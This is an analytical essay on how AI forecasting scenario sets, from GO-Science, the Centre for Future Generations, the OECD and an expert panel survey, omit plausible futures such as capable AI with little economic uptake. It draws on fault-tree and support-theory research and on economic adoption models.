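In this case, the narrower range was justified. In the stalled scenario of Hobbs and colleagues, the best AI systems of 2030 succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert about four hours. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, which tests AI systems, that put the figure at about 12 hours by February 2026, so the stall had already failed to happen by the month the scenario was published. GO-Science similarly justifies the floor on adoption on the grounds that AI use has already spread widely. That is a good reason to expect people to keep using AI, but weaker evidence that firms will use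 it for much more.

A range of outcomes for 2030 also gives readers little information about how AI might develop before then. Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios are not "collectively exhaustive" and point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. None of their four scenarios describes this.

Suppose progress continues through 2027 and then plateaus. An analyst starts with even odds between "progress continues" and "progress stalls" and takes one capability reading each quarter from the start of 2026. If each good reading multiplies the odds in favour of continued progress by four, they reach 65,536 to one by the end of 2027. If each flat reading then divides them by four, they return to even only at the end of 2029, just before the target year begins. The analyst would have been confident in continued progress for almost the whole of the plateau.

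### Striking out combinations

Teams rarely judge every full combination separately. The 2023 team tested each outcome of each uncertainty against every other outcome, looking for pairs that couldn't plausibly occur together. This saves a lot of work, but wrongly ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it. When each uncertainty has two outcomes, that is a quarter of the total, so one mistake would remove 8 of the 32 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations chose nine factors, which produce 512 combinations, so one mistake there would remove 128.

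The think tank published some of the scenarios it eliminated, along with its reasons. It ruled out a scenario in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race but AI cannot automate AI research, because governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that such automation brings. This political prediction is contestable, since governments have raced over technologies that could not improve themselves.

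Another elimination went wrong because of how the team defined its terms. In the Centre for Future Generations' set of factors, "clear front-runner" means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. "Narrow US AI leadership margin over China" means that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The team assumed that, without an international safety agreement, the two could not both be true.

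If the front-runner is American, that is correct. If the front-runner is Chinese, both statements are true, because a leading American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. As worded, the rule removes every future in which a Chinese developer leads the world by a year and no safety agreement exists. Such a lead is logically possible, though it may be improbable, and a government that worries about China's progress would presumably want it on the list.

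### Selecting a few futures to write up

The futures that a team drops at this step are live by its own standards, because it has already judged them plausible. In 2023 the Government Office for Science dropped eight such combinations and turned five into scenarios. It wanted the final scenarios to be diverse and interesting, qualities that have little to do with how probable they are.

It also left out largely benign futures and any new UK government policy, to provide difficult cases for testing policies. The same document calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so all five scenarios share an assumption that their drafters expected to be false. This does no harm in a stress test, because the official supplies the policy being tested. But when the scenarios are used for monitoring, the effects of a successful law could be mistaken for evidence about the technology.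 If new safety rules made serious incidents rare, for example, an analyst might conclude that AI had turned out to be less dangerous than expected.

The Centre for Future Generations made a similar choice about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Again, this is reasonable for planning. But if a powerful open-weight model came out and years passed without large-scale misuse, no scenario in the set would match. Anyone using the set to monitor events would then count the lack of misuse as evidence against the scenarios with powerful open-weight models, even though one had been released.

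A set with only two futures leaves out the most. If capability and uptake can each be high or low, there are four combinations, and a set that contrasts an AI revolution with an AI disappointment includes only two of them. The ministry's list left out both scenario C and a future in which firms make heavy use of modestly capable AI. The 2026 set from GO-Science includes a version of the modest-AI future but not of scenario C.

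### The empty corner of the 2026 set

GO-Science scored its five 2026 scenarios on all six uncertainties. The table places them by their scores for capability and adoption.

| | Adoption 1 | Adoption 2 | Adoption 3 | Adoption 4 | Adoption 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability 5** | | | | Take-Off | |
| **Capability 4** | | | | | |
| **Capability 3** | | | | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
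| **Capability 2** | | | | | |
| **Capability 1** | Slow Burn | | Open Frontier | | |

In Open Frontier, AI is modest but widely used, because cheap open-weight models let firms adopt it even though progress has slowed. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, so the top left of the table, where AI would be capable but little used, is empty. GO-Science concedes among its limitations that such a future "is possible" and adds that it could also mean fewer displaced workers.

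That corner was not empty in 2023. The next table sets the earlier scenarios beside their successors.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | What became of it in 2026 | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | 4 |
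| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | Merged into Take-Off; Augmented Growth took its place | 3 | 4 |

Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability score with a use score of only 2. It described powerful open-source models that did serious harm through accidents and misuse, which is only one of the reasons capable AI might be little used. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off because both dealt with AI that doesn't do what people intend. The merged scenario has a use score of 4, so the set lost its only example of capable AI with low use. The reason for the merger was unrelated to use, and nobody had to decide that the combination was implausible.

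Another revision had a similar effect. GO-Science lowered the adoption score of its most pessimistic scenario, Slow Burn, from 2 to 1, to show the lowest adoption it thought plausible for 2030. The lowest adoption now appears only alongside the lowest capability. Yet the constraints on adoption in Slow Burn are social acceptance, system reliability, legal liability and organisations' ability to adapt. Only reliability clearly depends on how good the AI is, so the others could also limit adoption of much better AI.

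GO-Science also sets out four conditions for its high-adoption scenarios. Regulation and public backlash must not hinder adoption, firms must have strong incentives to adopt AI, the UK must keep its access to the models, and organisations and their staff must change their behaviour enough. If, for illustration, each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66 percent of the time. Adoption could still be high if one condition failed. But when a scenario depends on several conditions, the set should also include a scenario in which at least one of them fails.

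Suppose the missing future arrives, and a department sees excellent test scores and hardly any economic growth. The closest match on those two indicators is Transformation Economy, where growth is weak because AI has put so many people out of work that consumers spend less, and because much of the profit goes abroad. The department would prepare for mass unemployment. It could spot the mistake from employment figures, but no other scenario in the set fits better. In Augmented Growth, unemployment is stable but the economy booms. In Slow Burn, the economy gains little and few people lose their jobs, but AI progress has slowed.

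### How far the builders' defence succeeds

Scenario builders have good answers to much of this, including that nobody can use hundreds of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for about ten to avoid overwhelming its readers, and accepted that it would lose some variations. Limiting the number is sensible, but it doesn't determine which futures to drop, and a team can still add an entry for the futures it leaves out. GO-Science partly does this by admitting a gap around low adoption, but the admission appears among the limitations, not among the five scenarios that officials test their policies against.

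The builders also gave no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues thought the future too uncertain to assign them, and the Centre for Future Generations considered it but decided to concentrate on the decisions that lead to each outcome. So they never claimed that an omitted future had no chance of happening. But an official who asks which of the five scenarios the country is in still rules out every other future, even without using numbers.

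A better defence is that the scenarios are meant to be mixed, since GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several. An official could quickly fill the empty corner by combining the capability of Take-Off with the adoption of Slow Burn. This works well for a stress test, but it doesn't work for monitoring unless the official writes the mixture down as a separate scenario with its own expected readings. If any mixture is allowed, every possible set of readings fits, and the indicators can't show which future is arriving.

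The last defence, that the sets were never meant for monitoring, is fair for Hobbs and colleagues, who offer their scenarios as a baseline for policy discussion. It is less convincing for GO-Science, which tells readers to ask how they would know they were moving towards one of the futures, and what they would need to "measure and monitor" to find out. GO-Science also hopes the whole of government will use its set as a shared baseline, in which case many departments would share its omissions.

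Comparing scenario sets from different organisations helps guard against missing futures, but less than it seems to, because the organisations draw on each other's work. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, also contributed to the think tank's scenarios and to the 2026 government set. The fastest scenarios from GO-Science and from Hobbs and colleagues describe their robots in the same words. If several sets leave out the same future, that may reflect a single shared judgement.

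Outside reviewers can help restore a future that a scenario set has left out. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that an arms race over AI would end in acute conflict. Expert reviewers suggested that rival countries might instead settle into a long standoff, and the team added this as a second ending.

Users of a scenario set can restore futures that were dropped when it was built, and GO-Science encourages departments to adapt its scenarios to their own fields. But in the example it publishes, the Department of Health and Social Care removed scenarios instead. The department assumed that AI would become advanced and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It still treated the depth of adoption as uncertain, but none of these three has an adoption score below 4. The two scenarios it removed, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are the ones in which public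 reluctance keeps AI out of some parts of health care.

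## Why forecasters give too little weight to what a list leaves out

Most builders of scenario sets admit that their lists are incomplete, but they leave it to readers to set aside some probability for futures that nobody described. Psychologists have tested whether people can do that, starting with a question about cars. They found that when entries are missing from a list, people assign most of the missing entries' probability to the ones that remain.

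### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure is at the top, branches below it show the main causes, and smaller branches show what could lead to each cause. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks that are too new or too rare for statistics, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste. Whoever draws the tree has to decide which causes to include, just as whoever writes a scenario set has to decide which scenarios to include.

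Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), used a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. College students thought about 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later overview of how people perceive risk, gives the instructions and main figures.

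Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one of two shortened versions. The "battery tree" kept the battery, fuel and other engine problems. The "ignition tree" kept the ignition system, the starting system and mischief. Both kept the branch for all other problems, and every group read a warning in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students who fully allowed for the missing branches would have added the probability of those branches to "all other problems". In the full tree, the three branches missing from the battery tree accounted for 39.0 percent of delays and "all other problems" for 7.8 percent. Students who saw the battery tree should therefore have given "all other problems" 46.8 percent, but they gave it 14.0 percent.

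| Percent of delays due to | Students, full tree | Students, battery tree | Students, ignition tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, battery tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
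| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |
| *Share of the missing probability that moved there* | | 16% | 28% | | 41% |

The students who saw the battery tree did hardly better than if they had never heard of the missing branches. If they had given those branches no probability and scaled up the rest in proportion, as normalisation does in Bayes' rule, "all other problems" would have risen from 7.8 to 12.8 percent and the battery from 26.4 to 43.2 percent. Their actual answers were 14.0 and 43.2 percent. The students who saw the ignition tree did somewhat better, giving "all other problems" 22.7 percent, compared with the 16.7 percent that scaling up alone would have produced.

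The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems harsh, because with the battery tree the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing probability to "all other problems", against 16 percent for the students, though only 29 mechanics took part across both trees. Still, they left more than half of it on the listed branches, even though they repaired starters and ignition systems for a living. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still failed to adjust completely.

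In a second study, the same team replicated the results with lay people and found that those who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A list that omits some causes of an event can therefore make the event itself seem rarer. If an official's briefing lists two obstacles to the use of AI in hospitals and omits three, the official may misjudge which obstacle will be to blame and also underestimate the chance that AI goes unused.

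These experiments compare people's answers with each other, not with repair records. An answer of 46.8 percent would have been consistent with those of the students who saw the full tree, but those students may have been wrong about cars. Other experiments compare people's estimates with true answers. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains some quantity, such as a failure rate, the true value should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. According to Slovic and colleagues, it falls outside 20 to 50 percent of the time. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did.

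### Why the probability stays on the listed branches

Psychologists have proposed three explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

Availability is the tendency to judge something probable if examples come to mind easily. A diagram that shows a car's battery but omits its starter motor makes people think of flat batteries without reminding them that the starter motor could be faulty. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's work on flood-plain residents, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. If availability is why people give too little weight to what a list leaves out, they need help thinking of what is missing.

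Ambiguity affects where people file the causes they do think of. Someone who sees the battery tree may well think of a loose wire to the starter motor, notice that loose connections appear under the battery, and count it there. That person hasn't forgotten anything, and their estimate for the battery is higher only because they now include more causes in that category. The remedy for ambiguity is to define the categories so that each cause fits only one.

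The last explanation, credibility, is that people trust whoever drew the tree. They assume a competent designer would show all the important causes, so a branch marked "all other problems" must be small. The inference would be quite sensible, and telling people not to rely on the designer should correct it.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity. To test credibility, they varied what they told participants about where the tree came from. They isolated availability by having people produce causes of a fault, and measured ambiguity by having people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates, and ambiguity made the problem worse wherever a tree's designers couldn't remove it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility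 explained none of the shortfall in their estimates for "all other problems".

The result for credibility suggests that disclaimers are unlikely to help much. GO-Science and other scenario builders warn that their scenarios are not exhaustive, and the students' instructions included a similar warning. Such a warning would work if readers trusted the list too much, but their difficulty is that no missing future comes to mind, and the warning doesn't supply one.

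Scenario sets are also very ambiguous. An analyst who notices that AI is very capable but that firms aren't using it may file this under "progress continues" or "AI disappoints", depending on which part seems more important. Either way, the analyst treats the observation as support for a listed scenario when it should have counted towards the possibilities the list leaves out.

It is uncertain how far results about cars apply to scenarios about the future. They may understate the problem, because the missing branches were large and familiar parts of a car, and nobody had to imagine a new kind of fault. Slovic and colleagues discuss risk assessments that contain harder cases. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, designers had treated five emergency cooling systems as independent, but their electrical cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five. The car results may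 also overstate the problem, because a scenario team can spend weeks on a question that the students answered in one sitting.

### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed, as a general explanation of such results, that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People can therefore give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. For example, they judge death from "homicide" to be less probable than death from "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although every homicide is one or the other.

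The theory assigns each description a level of support, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is then A's share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The important assumption concerns what happens when someone unpacks B, that is, replaces it with a more detailed description of the same thing. If B consists of B₁ and B₂, then

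s(B) ≤ s(B₁ or B₂) ≤ s(B₁) + s(B₂)

Naming the parts of B usually increases its support, and judging each part separately increases the total further.

Suppose an analyst must judge whether AI will transform the economy by 2030 or something else will happen. The transformation has a support of 6 and "something else" a support of 4, so the analyst gives the transformation a probability of 60 percent. A colleague then rewrites the alternative as "AI progress stalls, or firms are slow to use AI, or something else happens". The new wording covers the same possibilities, but it reminds the analyst of reasons to expect them, so the alternative's support rises to 6 and the transformation's probability falls to 50 percent. If the analyst had considered each of the three alternatives separately and found supports of 3, 3 and 2, the transformation's probability would have fallen to 43 percent.

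The analyst's original answers, 60 percent for the transformation and 40 percent for everything else, added up to 100 percent. Tversky and Koehler found that this is normal when people judge two possibilities, so the total doesn't reveal that the 40 percent is too low. The inconsistency appears only when people judge three or more possibilities separately, because the probabilities then tend to add up to more than 100 percent.

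Two other findings suggest that scenarios may be especially prone to the error. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The car question asked for a frequency (how many delays out of 100), but 2030 will happen only once, so an analyst has to judge a probability. The effect was also stronger when the evidence was compatible with several hypotheses. Record scores on AI tests fit both a future in which the economy booms and one in which firms barely use AI. An analyst who thinks about either future will find it probable, but won't count the same scores as evidence for a future that nobody mentions.

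Suppose analysts at the imaginary ministry who saw the boom, the stall and scenario C (capable AI in a flat economy) would give C 20 percent and "none of these" 5 percent. Analysts who saw only the boom and the stall should then give "none of these" 25 percent. If they moved the missing probability as the students and mechanics did, they would give "none of these" between 8 and 13 percent. That is much better than zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. But without a description of C, they could not work out what the indicators should look like if C were happening.

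Under support theory, unpacking any scenario, including a favourite one, raises its judged probability, so a longer list doesn't necessarily give the right answer. A report that spends 40 pages on the ways AI could transform the economy and one line on everything else has unpacked only the first. Someone could make a stall look likely by doing the reverse.

### How well unpacking works as a remedy

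People who plan searches for missing hikers face a similar problem. They divide the search area into segments and give each a probability, and they should also reserve some probability for the hiker having left the area. If they reserve too little, the team will keep searching the same area for too long.

Thirty-two men with experience of planning searches assigned probabilities in a fictional case of this kind. Those who first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first considered possibilities inside it. It is encouraging that such a short exercise affected experienced planners. However, considering possibilities inside the area probably lowered the other group's estimates, so the difference between the groups overstates the exercise's own effect. Most of the planners also gave the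 separate possibilities probabilities that added up to more than the whole, so unpacking can raise estimates too far.

How a possibility is unpacked also matters. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a fault tree had little effect on people's judgements, but that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. If the same is true of scenarios, people will give a future more weight when it has its own entry on the list than when it is mentioned among the limitations. GO-Science put capable AI with low adoption among the limitations.

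The examples also need to be plausible, because unpacking works by bringing reasons to mind and a far-fetched example brings few. An official who reads "none of these, for instance an asteroid destroys the data centres" may give the remainder less probability than one who reads only "none of these".

The experiments show that the first figure to come to mind for the remainder is likely to be too small, but not how large it should be. Some surveys about AI also have no equivalent of the "all other problems" option that everyone in the car experiments could answer, so respondents have nowhere to record the remainder.

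### Three scenarios for an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, runs a monthly survey on the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reports the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. One question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. The table shows parts of each description.

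| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Writing | Good short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a major prize |
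| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Self-driving cars | None can drive everywhere | Can go anywhere a human driver can | Also far safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road |

The question was about AI's capability, not its adoption, which, according to the introduction, regulation or social norms could limit. Experts predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" AI progress. There was no "none of these" option. The average answers were 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

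Because a scenario only has to be the "best matching" of the three, a future that fits none of the descriptions still counts under the nearest one. If AI in 2030 can do much less than the slow scenario describes, slow is still the correct answer. Likewise, rapid is the correct answer for any future that goes beyond its description.

This makes the set exhaustive, but the scenarios at both ends are broad. The 28 percent covers both a world with slow but useful household robots and one in which AI stopped improving in 2025, and no one can tell from the answers how much belongs to each. As happens when Bayes' rule is applied to an incomplete list, the probability of whatever is missing goes to the nearest listed scenario, and a reader who sees only the total may think that scenario itself is that probable.

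Murphy and colleagues came close to this mistake in their own summary, which described slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", with few improvements in capabilities. That description fits the missing scenario. Whether it also fits the slow scenario depends on how capable one thinks AI already was in 2025. A co-author of the report later said that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, while others thought the scenario required far too much of AI.

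### The missing low scenario

Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question within days of its publication, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Bouchard mainly objected that even the slowest scenario was very ambitious, close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything a person can). Bouchard thought the set should have started with a scenario in which AI stagnates or makes only modest progress.

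The descriptions were less far-fetched than Bouchard supposed, at least for programming. METR's 12-hour figure for software tasks in February 2026 suggests that this part of the slow scenario arrived within months, although the comparison is rough because METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. The household robots support Bouchard's view better. Bouchard noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032.

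The objection to the list holds however fast AI went on to improve, because a plateau was still a real possibility when the experts answered. The OECD team treated one as plausible as late as February 2026. A survey can measure how probable experts think a plateau is only if its list includes one.

Bouchard also suspected that the ambitious floor had pulled the experts' answers upwards, an effect called anchoring. As evidence that wording can matter this much, Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people answered as a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered as one chance in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning. In another survey, by AI Impacts, the median date for human-level AI shifted by 69 years when the question was about automating all "occupations" instead of all "tasks".

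These examples show that wording can have large effects, but they don't measure the effect in this case. The author who replied to Bouchard objected that the extinction result reflects the special difficulty of stating very small probabilities. That objection is fair, because nobody in this case was choosing between 5 percent and one in 15 million. To measure how the missing scenario affected the panel's answers, researchers would have to give some experts three options and others four, and no such comparison is known.

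It is hard to guess even whether a fourth, lower option would have moved answers down the scale. It would have if the lowest option, which was already ambitious, worked as an anchor. Support theory also predicts that splitting "slow" into two options would raise their combined share. But some experts may have chosen "slow," which got 28 percent, because they read it as a plateau. A separate plateau option might then have taken most of its share from "slow" and left the middle of the list almost unchanged. The car experiments can't settle this, because their participants had a remainder option, which they underused, and the panel had none.

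The author defended the question by saying that surveys have to balance completeness against brevity, because more scenarios mean more reading and tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tried versions that included a section on current capabilities. The author also said that this question was never meant to capture futures beyond either end of its scale, and that other questions in the survey covered a wider range.

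Some forecasting questions do include a disappointing outcome. One asked experts how the impact of AI by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 16 percent chance that it would be no greater than that of a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder, and a 32 percent chance that it would at least match that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. But this scale measures impact, so a very capable AI that hardly anyone uses would score as low as an AI that had stopped improving. A low score therefore can't replace the scenario missing from a question about capability.

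The trade-off is real, but it is a weak reason for leaving out this option. The three descriptions together run to more than two pages, and a fourth option, "clearly less progress than in the slow scenario", would have added one line. The experiments on unpacking suggest that experts would have given such a brief option too little weight, but their answers would at least have separated the two meanings of "slow". The problem extends beyond the panel because a later survey of economists uses the same three scenarios.

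### Vote shares reported as probabilities

Bouchard raised another problem, which would have remained even if the list had left nothing out. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would vote for each scenario in 2030, but Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as chances, writing that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

A share of votes and a probability are different quantities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning, which could easily be 90 percent. Two experts who disagree sharply about AI could give the panel's question the same answer:

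- One thinks that rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. If it happens, 90 percent of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15 percent will vote for it anyway. The expected share of votes is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 22.5 percent.
- The other thinks that rapid progress has a 50 percent chance. If it happens, only 45 percent of the panel will admit it, and if it doesn't, nobody will vote for it. The expected share is 0.5 × 0.45, again 22.5 percent.

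The expected share equals the probability if the expert believes the whole panel will vote together and be right, but few people would assume that of 339 experts who already disagree about what AI can do. The respondents may not have made such calculations anyway. At least one later said he had answered as if asked for his own probability, so the average mixes answers to two different questions in unknown proportions.

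The institute asked about votes because they can be counted, which lets it reward accurate forecasters. It could not have scored direct forecasts, since in 2030 there will be no official record of whether progress was slow or rapid. It could still have rewarded accuracy if it had asked the experts for both their own probabilities and the vote they expected.

Murphy and colleagues accepted the criticism after Bouchard and another forum writer, titotal, pressed it. By 2 December 2025 they had changed the report, which now says that the average expert on the panel, known as LEAP, thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. They made the same correction to their public summary, including the 28 percent figure for the slow scenario. This was one of 18 questions, although two others also asked what percentage of the panel would give a certain answer.

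The new wording accurately describes the experts' predictions, but it doesn't change the list they chose from. A panellist who concludes in 2030 that AI has fallen well short of the slow scenario will still have to vote for that scenario.

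## Capable AI with slow or little economic uptake as an omitted scenario

If the economy of 2030 looks much as it would have without AI, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Capability stall: AI stops improving, or nearly does.
- Slow use: AI keeps improving, but firms are slow to use it.
- Use without output: people use AI widely, but the official statistics show little extra output.

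Forecasters who expect a "slow economic effect" may mean any of these. Even scenario C from the ministry's example, in which AI is capable but the economy stays flat, covers both slow adoption and adoption that doesn't raise output.

The three scenarios would look different in an insurance company's claims department. In a capability stall, AI drafts good letters but can't judge disputed claims, so the staff still judge them. Under slow use, AI could judge those claims as cheaply and reliably as the staff, but the company's lawyers won't allow it and its computer systems can't support it. Under use without output, every clerk works with AI all day, but the department settles no more claims than before because each claim still waits three weeks for a surveyor's visit.

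The number of claims settled per clerk is the same in each case, but the following years could be very different. If AI capabilities have stalled, little changes until somebody builds better AI. If the AI is capable but the company has been slow to use it, a new ruling on liability could let the company hand over much of the work within months. If the company uses AI but doesn't settle more claims, better AI would hardly help, and the company would gain more by hiring surveyors.

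### The stages between a capability and its effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for expecting slow adoption. In an essay published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades to appear. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, divides the process into four stages.

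| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI | Making a capable model reliable enough to use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and concerns about safety |
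| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. Measures of the same stage can also diverge. Narayanan cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, though it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. An analyst who counted only users would see rapid uptake and miss how little work AI assisted.

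Radiology shows that an AI capability can fail to have its expected effect on jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites a projection that the profession will grow for decades, and adds that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists have an identified skill that AI lacks. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

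In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. If they are right about what their view implies, a capability indicator has a likelihood ratio close to one between slow uptake and fast transformation, meaning that the same reading is about equally likely in either scenario. Watching benchmarks can rule out a capability stall, but it can't settle how quickly capable AI will affect the economy.

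Their guide suggests another reason why scenario sets leave out slow use. Critics have asked Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, but they have declined because they think such detailed scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Their position is reasonable, but it means that even people who have thought hard about slow use have not written the scenario missing from other people's lists.

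### Why a new technology can take decades to raise output

The economic historian Paul David described the standard example of slow uptake in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to supply half, and electricity did little to speed up manufacturing productivity growth until the 1920s.

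Part of the delay came from slow adoption, since few owners wanted to scrap a working steam plant. But factories that bought motors often gained little at first, because many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

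In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology have to invest heavily in training, new processes and other things that statisticians mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments and too high when they pay off.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each process 10 orders a day, and five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. The other 95 process 950 orders a day, so output per employee falls from 10 to 9.5. If the new process later lets 100 employees process 1,150 orders a day, measured productivity rises 21 percent from its low point, but some of that gain came from the year of redesign.

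The J-curve gives a reason to think that AI use may only temporarily fail to raise output. The argument is easy to misuse, because productivity can also stay flat for years after the arrival of a technology that will never raise it. Analysts who cite the J-curve should be able to point to the investment expected to produce later gains, such as staff attending training courses or managers reorganising departments.

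### A model in which capability and use enter only as a product

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, offer a model that helps to separate the three futures. The institute belongs to the AI company Anthropic, though the paper gives the views of its authors alone. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task as many instances, such as one contract. Three quantities determine how much AI raises productivity:

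- m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects.
- d, for diffusion, is the share of the instances of those tasks that people or firms actually perform with AI.
- a is the gain on each such instance, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.30 means 35 percent higher productivity, and 0.80 means that productivity more than doubles.

The model's main result concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. As a first approximation,

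rise in TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the share of income that goes to labour. The product m × d is the share of all task instances that AI performs. Since m and d always appear together, AI that affects half of all tasks but that firms use a tenth of the time has the same effect as AI that affects a tenth of all tasks but that firms use half of the time.

Korinek and colleagues describe a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario for 2030, without giving them probabilities. GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one, where unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. From each scenario to the next, m, d and a all rise.

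The first four rows of the table use the paper's own values. The last three are a new calculation, not one of the paper's scenarios. They combine the extreme scenario's value of m with the value of d that Korinek and colleagues estimate for mid-2026.

| | m | d | a | Task instances AI performs | Approximate rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30–0.45 | 1.4% | 0.3–0.4% |
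| Modest, 2030 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 4% | 0.7% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 12% | 3.2% |
| Extreme, 2030 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 30% | 14.4% |
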